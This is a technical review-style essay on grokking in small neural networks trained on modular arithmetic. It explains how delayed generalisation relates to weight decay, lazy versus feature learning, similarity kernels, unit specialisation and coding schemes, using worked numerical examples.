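# Representation geometry and unit specialisation in neural networks during grokking

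## Grokking and the activations inside the network

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early but learns to handle unseen data only much later. During the delay, which can last a thousand times as long as the fitting did, the network gets every training example right and most other examples wrong. Then, with no new data or change of procedure, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*, after training small networks on arithmetic at OpenAI. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where "grok" means to understand something completely.

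Accuracy curves show when a network generalises but not what happens inside it beforehand. Researchers have described two easily confused patterns in the network's activations. In one, different inputs come to produce similar activations. In the other, individual neurons each come to respond to a single feature of the input.

### The first experiments

Power and colleagues wrote out the full table of equations for an operation, such as addition or division, on a limited set of numbers. They then trained a network on some of the equations and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The network could learn such relations only from the equations, much as a Sudoku player fills in blanks from the other cells.

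In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved until about step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000.

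Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it penalises confident mistakes most. In the same run, loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began to fall. By this measure, the network got worse on unseen equations for roughly the first tenth of the delay. Accuracy did not show this because it was already near its minimum.

Power and colleagues deliberately made this an extreme case, switching off weight decay (explained below) to show how late generalisation can begin. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. On one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

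### Modular addition and a network that learns it

Most later work uses modular addition, in which the network is given a and b and must predict the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number P. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With P = 97 there are 9,409 pairs and 97 possible answers. Experimenters train the network on a random subset of the pairs and hold out the rest. Because the number of pairs is finite, they can record the network's response to every possible input, which makes its internal geometry easier to study.

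Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reduced the network to about the simplest that will do the job. The input is one-hot, meaning that a list of P zeros with a single 1 stands for each number. For P = 5, the number 3 becomes (0,0,0,1,0) and 4 becomes (0,0,0,0,1), and the two lists joined end to end make the input x. One layer of weights W turns x into a set of hidden numbers h, and a second layer V turns those into P scores, of which the highest is the network's answer:

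$$h = \phi(Wx), \qquad f = Vh.$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Gromov's $\phi$ squares each number; the common alternative, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some papers call this architecture a two-layer network and others a one-hidden-layer network.

A unit is one hidden neuron, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. With one-hot inputs, a unit adds two weights, one for a and one for b, and applies ReLU to the sum. If a unit's weight for a = 3 is 0.4 and its weight for b = 4 is 0.5, its activation for the pair (3, 4) is 0.9. If the second weight were −0.7, the sum would be negative and the activation would be zero.

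The activation matrix collects the activations of one layer across all inputs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) define it in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* with a row for each of the P² input pairs and a column for each unit. A row holds everything that the next layer receives about one pair, and a column holds one unit's responses to all pairs. In a small run from *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), with P = 17 and 128 units, the matrix has 289 rows and 128 columns. This run is a typical case of grokking at small scale. The network fitted its 158 training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% accuracy on the other pairs after about 10,500.

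The encoder is every layer up to the last hidden one, and the readout is the final linear layer that turns activations into outputs. In Gromov's network, the encoder is W together with $\phi$, and the readout is V. The readout receives only the activations, so two pairs with identical activations must produce the same output. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses similar reasoning to explain how a network can generalise. It splits its network earlier, just after the vectors that represent a and b, and the next step adds those vectors and passes on the sum. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it.

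### Weight decay, lazy learning and feature learning

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each training step. The settings in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) multiply each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight would halve in about 700 steps if gradient updates did not offset the decay. Gradient updates do offset it for weights that keep the loss low, while the other weights shrink towards zero.

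A network can fit data without changing its hidden features much. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training. Write $w_0$ for the initial weights. In lazy learning the output stays close to its linear approximation around them,

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0),$$

from the start of training to the end. The hidden weights may move, but so little relative to their size that the activations stay near their random starting values, and the fitting falls to the readout. In feature learning the hidden features themselves change. Take a unit that at the start responds strongly to an arbitrary scatter of pairs. After lazy learning it still responds to almost the same scatter, and the readout has found some weighted sum of many such units that gives the right training answers. After feature learning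 it might respond to the pairs whose sum is 2.

Chizat and colleagues showed that, in one kind of network, changing only the size of the initial weights can determine whether the hidden units adapt to the task. They used training data generated by a reference network with three hidden units. When the initial weights were small, the trained network's units turned towards the directions of those three. With large initial weights, the units barely moved, but the training loss still fell to near zero. Performance on new data got worse as the initial weights grew. A good fit to the training data therefore doesn't show that the hidden features have adapted to the task.

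### How experimenters lengthen the delay

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) defines the delay as the number of steps between 99% accuracy on the training set and 99% on the held-out set. (Other papers use 90%.) In its standard run, on arithmetic modulo 97 with a fifth of the pairs for training, the network reached 99% on the training set at step 1,000 and on the held-out set at step 33,000. Of five repeats that differed only in the random seed, four had delays from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one had not generalised after 400,000 steps. A twofold difference in delay between two single runs could therefore easily be due to the seed alone.

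In the same run, held-out accuracy on the plateau was about 20%, which Manir and Rupa describe as near chance, although chance among 97 answers is about 1%. The accuracy is probably higher because their network adds the vectors for a and b, which makes (3, 4) and (4, 3) the same input, and about a fifth of the held-out pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. Concatenated one-hot inputs do not give this advantage because they preserve the order of a and b.

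Experimenters who want a longer delay usually start from larger weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the effect by the norm of the weights, their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). Once the network has fitted the training data, the loss hardly pushes on the weights any more, and weight decay of strength $\gamma$ shrinks the norm as $e^{-\gamma t}$. If solutions that generalise lie near some smaller norm $w_c$, getting there from a norm $w_0$ takes a time of about

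$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0 / w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits, where it does not normally occur, by increasing the initial weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that a class of smooth networks has a sharp transition at a time of the same form. They also tested modular addition with ReLU units, where scaling up the initial weights, by as much as 100 times, progressively delayed the jump in test accuracy.

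Small training sets also delay generalisation. On a table of permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was about 25–30% of the data, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set did not rise, and may have fallen. In *Exploring Grokking*, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97 with different shares of the pairs. At 45%, the test curve had a similar shape to the training curve and lagged modestly behind it. At 30%, the network fitted its training pairs after about 200 steps and generalised fully after 9,100. At 15%, it did not generalise within 25,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Generalisation seems to require a minimum share of the data. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues calculate a minimum of roughly 40% of the pairs for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. Below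 that, the training set usually no longer determines a single arrangement of the number vectors.

Weak weight decay also delays grokking. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) gives the cleanest measurement, from one-layer transformers with twelve seeds per setting. The delay was proportional to the decay strength to the power −1.02, so halving the decay roughly doubles the delay. This holds only within limits. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks to tell whether the first three digits of a binary string contain an odd number of 1s. With too little decay, the networks only memorised the training data. With more, they grokked. With still more, training and test loss fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing.

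Grokking does not require weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation, but Gromov's networks did, under plain gradient descent, and so did the headline run of Power and colleagues. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay and a weight norm that rose throughout training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm at a chosen value during training. Their networks generalised at every norm they were held to, but the time needed grew exponentially with the norm. By the fitted exponent, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles that time. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, altered the effect. The norm seems to affect how long grokking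 takes rather than whether it happens, at least in networks without such rescaling.

The initial weight scale and weight decay affect what an experimenter will see inside the network. Large initial weights produce lazy learning, in which features change little and so stay near-random early in training. Late feature change in such a run is therefore partly a result of the setup. Weight decay shrinks activations along with weights, so any comparison of activations before and after generalisation has to separate that shrinkage from a real reorganisation.

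### What changes while accuracy is flat

The network reorganises internally during the delay before it generalises. Nanda and colleagues tracked a transformer as it learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. Its training and test loss were both flat between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The finished network builds its answers from a few wave-like components. When they deleted these components from the outputs at each stage of training, the resulting increase in training loss grew steadily over the same period. The network was already relying more on these components to answer the training pairs, and it later used them to solve the unseen pairs.

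Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied the hidden activations in twenty runs with P = 31 and 512 units. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the network got every training pair right and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals they fitted a separate readout to the current activations, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. This readout reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own readout did, so the encoder was good enough to support generalisation well before the network's own answers generalised. Their training method takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which makes it well suited to moving the weights when the loss is flat. An ordinary optimiser may not behave the same way.

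They also measured how much of the variation in the activations depends only on the sum a + b. Over the same window, that share rose from about 2% to 12%. Because the measure adds up over all units, ten units that each respond to one sum can score exactly the same as ten units that each respond to a mix of all ten sums.

So the kind of change remains an open question, and one can look for it in the rows or the columns of the activation matrix. In addition modulo 5, the pairs (3, 4) and (0, 2) both have the answer 2. Their rows may become more similar, which would change how the inputs relate to each other. Or the values in a single column may become large for the pairs that sum to 2 and small for the rest, which would change what one unit responds to. Both may happen in the same run.

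## Similar inputs and selective units: two readings of the same activations

Comparing the rows of the activation matrix shows which inputs get similar responses from the layer, and comparing its columns shows which units respond in similar ways. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) describes the same two views of brain recordings, where the rows are stimuli and the columns are neurons. Two layers can have identical relations between their inputs and still have quite different units. A finding about one comparison can be mistaken for a finding about the other because the two share much of their mathematics.

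### Two comparisons, one set of eigenvalues

Call the activation matrix H, with n rows (inputs) and N columns (units). The similarity matrix, or kernel, is

$$K = \frac{1}{N} H H^\top.$$

The entry of K for two inputs is the product of each unit's activations on the two inputs, averaged over units. If the layer's activations are (1,1,0,0) on one input and (1,0,1,0) on the other, one unit in four is active on both, so the similarity is 0.25. K is n × n however many units the layer has, so researchers can use it to compare layers of different widths.

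The covariance between units needs one step first, called centring: subtract from each column its mean over the inputs. With $H_c$ for the centred matrix, the unit covariance is

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H_c^\top H_c.$$

A diagonal entry of C is the variance of one unit's activation across inputs. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two units rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls.

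C compares units and K compares inputs, but after centring they have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor. (An eigenvector of such a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. For C, the eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions.) Let $K_c = H_c H_c^\top / N$ and suppose that v is an eigenvector of $K_c$ with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, so that $H_c H_c^\top v = N\lambda v$. Multiplying both sides by $H_c^\top$ gives

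$$H_c^\top H_c\,(H_c^\top v) = N\lambda\,(H_c^\top v).$$

So $H_c^\top v$ is an eigenvector of $C$, with eigenvalue $N\lambda/n$. The argument also works in reverse, so each nonzero eigenvalue of $C$ matches one of $K_c$. In the small run from the last section, with 289 input pairs and 128 units, each nonzero eigenvalue of $C$ is 128/289, or about 0.44, times the matching eigenvalue of $K_c$.

Effective dimension depends only on these eigenvalues. The usual measure is the participation ratio,

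$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. The rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, but tiny eigenvalues barely change the participation ratio. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.01 give a rank of 3 and a participation ratio of 2.02. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so K and C have the same participation ratio once centred. The uniform shrinkage of activations that weight decay can cause doesn't change it either.

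Two details of the calculation can change the number a good deal. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, distinguish centring each column over the inputs, as above, from centring each row over the units, and the two generally give different dimensions. They also show that small samples bias the participation ratio downwards. With P inputs, Q units and a true dimension γ, the measured value follows roughly

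$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

when all three are large and the rows and columns have fairly even sizes. A true dimension of 100, measured on 100 inputs and 100 units, comes out at about 33. In modular addition an experimenter can record every unit on every possible pair, so nothing is missing from the sample. The bias can return when someone uses only the training pairs, or reads a difference between a narrow network and a wide one as a difference in what they learned. It also matters which matrix the eigenvalues come from, since *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) reports participation ratios for weight matrices as well as for activations.

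### Three codes with the same similarity matrix

Take four inputs, two from class A and two from class B, and a layer of four units. Both inputs in a class produce the same activations. Here are three ways the layer might encode the classes:

| Code | Activations for A | Activations for B |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Sparse | (1.41, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1.41, 0, 0) |
| Analog | (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) | (0.99, 0.14, −0.14, −0.99) |

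In the redundant code, two units respond to class A and two to class B. In the sparse code, one unit responds to A and another to B, both more strongly than in the redundant code, and the other two are inactive. In the analog code, every unit responds to both classes, with differing strengths and signs.

The similarity of two A inputs is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 in the redundant code. In the sparse code it is 1.41²/4, which is also 0.5, and in the analog code it is four times 0.71², divided by 4, which is 0.5 again. The two B inputs give the same value in each code. Between A and B, the products are all zero in the redundant and sparse codes, while in the analog code the positive and negative products cancel. With the A inputs first, all three codes therefore have the similarity matrix

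$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the effective dimension is 2. Centring lowers it to 1, because the mean activation vector lies halfway between the vectors for A and B, and subtracting it leaves two equal and opposite vectors on a single line. Both figures are the same for all three codes, so neither the similarity matrix nor the effective dimension shows which code the layer uses.

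*Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, each class activates a single unit and the others are silent. In the other, each class activates half the units. Both cases give the same similarity matrix up to an overall scale, although the layer depends on two units in the first case and on all of them in the second.

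Fitting a new readout to the activations also fails to distinguish two codes with the same similarities over all inputs, if the fit penalises the squared size of the readout weights. The best weights are then a weighted sum of the training inputs' activation vectors, so the output for a new input depends only on its similarities to the training inputs, and both codes give the same predictions. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte similarly prove that, for recordings with Gaussian noise, the similarity matrix determines how well any feature can be decoded. They also note that an analysis based on this matrix ignores whether a few neurons or the whole population carry the information.

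Much of the theory has the same limit. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* describes a way to analyse learning in very wide networks by tracking only the similarity matrix of each hidden layer. Such a theory can predict which inputs will come to have similar representations during training, but it needs more than these matrices to predict whether units will specialise.

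### Rotating the unit axes

The three codes are rotations of one another. Each input is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a rotation turns all the points together, keeping their lengths and the angles between them. (Mirror images count as rotations here.) In symbols, a rotation replaces H with HO, where O is a matrix satisfying $OO^\top = I$, and the similarity matrix becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}(HO)(HO)^\top = \frac{1}{N} H O O^\top H^\top = \frac{1}{N} H H^\top = K.$$

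The unit covariance does change, from C to $O^\top C O$, but its eigenvalues do not.

Replacing the first two units of the sparse code with their sum and difference, each divided by 1.41, rotates the activations by 45 degrees (with a reflection). Class A then gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and class B gives (1, −1, 0, 0). The similarities are still 0.5 and 0. Before the rotation, the first unit responded to A but not to B. Afterwards it has the same activation for every input, so it carries no information about the class.

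The next layer can undo a rotation if its readout weights change from V to VO. The outputs and the sum of the squared readout weights stay the same, so weight decay on the readout favours neither version. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of two successive linear layers, where the hidden activations can be rotated freely and a single unit could represent any feature. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that shifting all the activations is also harmless to a linear decoder if it has an adjustable constant term and a penalty on squared weights.

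Most real networks have less freedom than this because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. ReLU units, for example, could not produce the rotated code above, because it contains a −1 and their activations cannot be negative. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study nonnegative codes that allow a linear readout with the smallest combined penalty on activity and weights. They prove that if the units' response curves are "different enough", all the optimal codes contain the same unit responses. Under those conditions, the similarity matrix does reveal what single units respond to.

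In the worked example, the similarity between A and B is an average of products, one per unit. ReLU activations are never negative, so if the average is zero, every product is zero and no unit responds to both classes. A ReLU layer with this similarity matrix must therefore have class-specific units, which rules out the analog code. The matrix does not determine how many units respond to each class, or whether the code is redundant or sparse. The inference also requires the similarity to be exactly zero and computed before centring, because centring introduces negative values.

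Experiments on trained networks suggest that the unit axes are meaningful. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a measure that pairs up the units of two networks, and tests how the match changes under gradual rotation of one network's axes. The original axes of differently built and differently trained networks matched better than chance, whereas rotation would make no difference if the axes were arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* randomly rotates a layer and trains the later layers to compensate. It concludes that the axes matter, but that no particular set of axes is necessary for a given accuracy. I take these results as a reason to examine units directly, since above-chance alignment falls far short of showing that each unit represents one feature.

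Equally selective units can also produce different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) sets four units evenly around a ring of inputs, each active over half the ring. Suppose a unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero where the cosine is negative. With preferred directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the inputs at 0° and 90° each activate a different single unit. If all four preferred directions rotate by 45°, each of those inputs activates two units at 0.71, and one of those units is shared. The dot product of the two inputs' activations rises from 0 to 0.5, though the units are as selective as before. A change in similarity between two inputs is therefore weak evidence of a change in specialisation.

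### Why the activation function affects the code

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky work out which coding scheme a trained network is likely to have. They define a unit's code as the subset of classes that activate it, and a coding scheme as the collection of codes in a layer. In the sparse scheme, only a few units have codes. In the redundant scheme, a large group of units shares each code. In the analog scheme, all units respond to all classes, but with different strengths.

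Their networks add up the contributions of N hidden units and divide by N:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(z_i(x)),$$

where $z_i$ is the input to unit i, φ is the activation function and $a_i$ is the unit's readout weight. Contributions with random signs mostly cancel, and after division by N almost nothing remains of them. To produce outputs of normal size, the activations have to line up with the readout weights, which puts the network in the feature-learning regime. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky then consider all the weight settings that fit the training data, count settings with smaller weights as more probable, and calculate what a typical one looks like when the network and the training set are both very large. The preference for small weights plays the part of weight decay.

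The clearest cases come from an artificial task with mutually perpendicular inputs randomly assigned to three classes, which make up a half, a quarter and a quarter of the data. Linear networks, where φ leaves its input unchanged, develop an analog code, in which the readout weights follow a bell curve across units and each unit's average response to a class is a graded function of its readout weights. No unit stands out, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the outputs nor the sum of the squared weights. Nothing therefore favours the axes on which one unit would represent one class.

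With a sigmoidal φ, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the code is redundant. Each unit has one of a few possible sets of readout weights, rather than weights drawn from a continuous range, and units with the same set share a code. In a network of 500 units, three large groups each responded to two of the three classes, and a small group responded to all three. The levelling-off helps explain the sharing. Because a unit's activation cannot exceed 1, a single unit could produce the same output as many only with a huge readout weight. The penalty grows with the square of that weight, so spreading the output over many units gives a smaller penalty.

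Doubling a ReLU unit's input doubles its activation, with no upper limit, so a unit can grow in both its activation and its readout weight. In a layer of 500 units, a unit with both about 22 times larger than usual contributes about 500 times as much, enough to offset the division by N. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found three such units, one for each class. The other 497 shared a single code and carried little information about the task. Producing an output with one ReLU unit adds no more to the squared-weight penalty than dividing it among identical copies, because a unit's contribution and its penalty grow at the same rate.

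Besides the activation function, the target output for the wrong classes also affected the codes in the sigmoidal networks. With that target at 0.1, there were units for each single class and each pair of classes. Raising it to 0.5, with the data unchanged, removed all the single-class units. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, a neuroscience modelling study, also finds that selectivity in networks trained on two-way classification depends on the activation function and the initial connections.

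These results describe networks at equilibrium, after long training with added noise, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky do not study grokking. In the few runs where they follow the approach to equilibrium, the loss falls quickly and a rough code appears, which the weight penalty then slowly sharpens after the training data have been fitted. Without noise, sigmoidal networks could reach the same redundant code, but ReLU networks ended with a less sparse one from every starting point tested. Most grokking experiments add no such noise, so three dominant units may not appear in them. The theory also ties the strength of the weight penalty to training set size, which is uncommon in practice.

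The order of events resembles grokking, but the labels in the artificial task were random, so a clean code can form on the training inputs even when there is no rule to generalise. Sigmoidal networks trained on 100 images from three classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, also had a clear redundant code on those images, but on new images the code disappeared and the predictions were almost random. When the training data were 100 handwritten digits from three classes, the code mostly carried over to new digits and the network generalised well. Experimenters therefore have to measure the units on held-out inputs to connect specialisation with generalisation.

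### Four meanings of "correlated"

Papers on this subject use "correlated" for at least four different relations, each with different implications for how the layer encodes inputs, which units one can remove, and what one can learn from a single unit.

**Two inputs have similar activation vectors.** The similarity matrix records this relation between rows. A linear readout will tend to give such inputs similar outputs, which helps if they have the same answer and hurts otherwise. Similarity does not help with pruning, the removal of units from a trained network. In the worked example, let each class's score be the dot product of the input's activations with that class's activation vector. In all three codes, a B input scores 2 for B and 0 for A. Deleting one unit that responds to B changes these scores to 1 and 0 in the redundant code, so the answer is still right. In the sparse code, both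 scores become 0, so B inputs can no longer be identified. In the analog code, deleting the fourth unit leaves 1.02 for B and 0.70 for A, so the answer is right by a narrow margin.

**Two units have similar responses.** This is a relation between columns. If two units always rise and fall in proportion, each is a copy of the other up to scale and a constant, so either can be deleted if the readout is adjusted. Sparse codes have fewer redundant units. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* describes them as easy to read but extremely sensitive to the loss of neurons, although removing their silent units has no effect. Correlation can overstate redundancy when there are few classes. In the worked example, every pair of active units has a correlation of +1 or −1 in all three codes, even the single A unit and the single B unit of the sparse code, because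 an input that is not A must be B. With three equally common classes, the correlation between two such single-class units would be −0.5.

**A unit's response follows some quantity in the data.** Specialisation is a claim of this kind, and it means little unless the quantity is named. The quantity might be the class, the energy of a physical system, or a frequency in modular addition, where researchers often use the inverse participation ratio of a unit's weights (a different measure from the participation ratio above). A high correlation is not enough by itself. In the analog code, the first unit's activation is 0.71 for A and 0.99 for B, so it correlates perfectly with the class but accounts for only 2% of the layer's variance, while the fourth unit accounts for 72%. A unit may also follow one quantity closely and respond to several others. Nor does specialisation show that a unit is indispensable.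 *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* distinguishes the number of stimuli that one neuron responds to from the number of neurons that respond to one stimulus. In the redundant code, each unit is specialised for a class but has a duplicate.

**All inputs have nearly the same activation vector.** Researchers often call this collapse. If it is complete, every unit is constant, so no readout can distinguish the inputs and there is no information about the input for pruning to preserve. A milder version can come from a large background activation that all inputs share. Adding 10 to every activation in the redundant code gives (11, 11, 10, 10) for A and (10, 10, 11, 11) for B. The cosine similarity of the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.995, and the effective dimension before centring falls from 2 to 1.005. But a readout with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) still gives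 2 for A and −2 for B, and each unit still distinguishes the classes. Centring removes the background. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, centres its data before computing effective dimension because the mean direction would otherwise dominate the eigenvalues.

In neural collapse, the inputs within each class converge on one activation vector, while the vectors for different classes stay equally far apart. All three codes in the worked example fit this description. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky note that any rotation of the units preserves neural collapse, whereas only reordering them preserves a coding scheme. Finding neural collapse therefore shows how the inputs are arranged, but an experimenter still has to look at the columns to find out what the units do.

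## How the similarities between inputs change

The first geometric account of grokking concerned the vectors that a network looks up for single numbers, before any hidden layer combines them. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues used a model that adds the vectors for a and b and passes the sum to the rest of the network (the decoder). They found that the model generalised when these vectors formed a regular pattern. Later work examined the last hidden layer, where researchers disagree about whether inputs with the same answer start to become similar from the beginning of training or only after the network has fitted its training data.

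### Parallelograms, lines and rings

When the vectors for a and d have the same sum as those for b and c, as in the earlier example of 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, and a decoder that has learned one pair also gets the other right. Liu and colleagues trace these parallelograms to training pairs that have the same answer. The decoder must give the same output for both pairs, and they assume it never does so for two different vector sums, so the two sums have to become equal.

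A few coincidences can determine the whole arrangement. Take ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 3, with five of the ten possible pairs in the training set: (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Write $E_k$ for the vector of the number k. Since 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, training requires

$$E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, \qquad E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2.$$

If $E_0 = u$ and $E_1 = u + v$, the first equation gives $E_2 = u + 2v$ and the second gives $E_3 = u + 3v$. The four vectors are evenly spaced on a line. The unseen pair (1, 3) now has the sum $2u + 4v$, the same as the training pair (2, 2), so the decoder outputs 4.

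Liu and colleagues turned this into what physicists call an effective theory, a simplified model that leaves out most of the detail. It ignores the decoder and lets the vectors move downhill on the loss

$$\ell = \frac{\text{average of } |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2}{\sum_k |E_k|^2},$$

where the average runs over all coincidences i + j = m + n in the training set. Dividing by the total size of the vectors means that they can't lower the loss just by shrinking.

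This theory gives the minimum training share of about 40% mentioned earlier, above which the training set is likely to force the vectors onto a line. Any departure from the line then shrinks exponentially, and on average faster with more data, so the theory predicts that larger training sets shorten the delay. Trained networks showed the same trend, but the predicted and measured numbers of steps agreed only roughly, perhaps because the theory has no decoder.

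In modular addition, 0 comes after the last number, so the numbers belong on a circle rather than a line, which would put those two far apart. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted the vectors representing the numbers along their two directions of greatest variance. The plot showed no structure while the network was only fitting its training data, but showed a circle once the network generalised perfectly.

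The parallelogram argument does not carry over exactly to a ring. Put each number a at the angle 2πa/P on a circle of radius 1. The sum of two vectors is then

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{P}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{P},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{P}\right).$$

All pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, but their distance from the centre depends on a − b. With P = 5, the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 4) both have the answer 1, yet their sums lie 1.62 and 0.62 from the centre, on opposite sides. The later layers have to learn to treat them alike. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary distance is the wrong measure for a decoder that divides the plane into slices.

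They also varied how fast the number vectors and the decoder learned. A fast decoder with slow vectors memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to memorisation and those that led to prompt generalisation. On this account, the delay in generalisation comes from a mismatch between the two learning speeds. Later work on hidden layers also uses this idea.

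### The lazy-to-rich theory

Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a late change from lazy learning to feature learning, which they call rich learning. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(w, x) \cdot \nabla_w f(w, x').$$

The tangent kernel's entry for inputs x and x′ measures how much a small training step on x would change the output for x′. If training changed only the readout, the gradient would be the list of activations, and the tangent kernel would equal the similarity matrix apart from a constant factor.

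Before the transition, the kernel stays close to the values set by the random initial weights. The network's output for a new input is then a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. Random similarities can be enough to fit the training data but useless for new inputs. After the transition, the kernel changes, and inputs become similar in ways that suit the task.

The clearest example is a task in which the network must learn half the square of one particular combination of its D inputs. Each unit applies the function $h + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$, and in a wide network the initial kernel is

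$$K(x, x') = x \cdot x' + \epsilon^2 (x \cdot x')^2.$$

The first term supports linear functions and the second quadratic ones. When ε is small, the kernel strongly favours linear functions, which don't help with a purely quadratic target. The number of examples needed grows as D² for a lazy network, which keeps this kernel, but only as D for one that learns features by aligning its weights with the target. With an intermediate number of examples, a lazy network fails and a feature-learning network can succeed. In one run, the test loss rose at first because the network was fitting the training data partly with a linear function. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights started to align with the target and the test loss fell.

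The output scale α, a constant that multiplies the network's output, is one of two settings that control the delay in this task. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights change the output enough to fit the training data, so the features can stay as they were. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it.

The other setting is how well the initial kernel matches the task. Kumar and colleagues varied the match by replacing the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel. The lazy network learns these patterns more easily when their eigenvalues are larger. With the first eigenvector as the target, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. So grokking needed an initial match that was poor, but still good enough for the available data to make up the difference. In the quadratic task, a worse initial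 match led to a lower final test loss because it forced the network to learn features.

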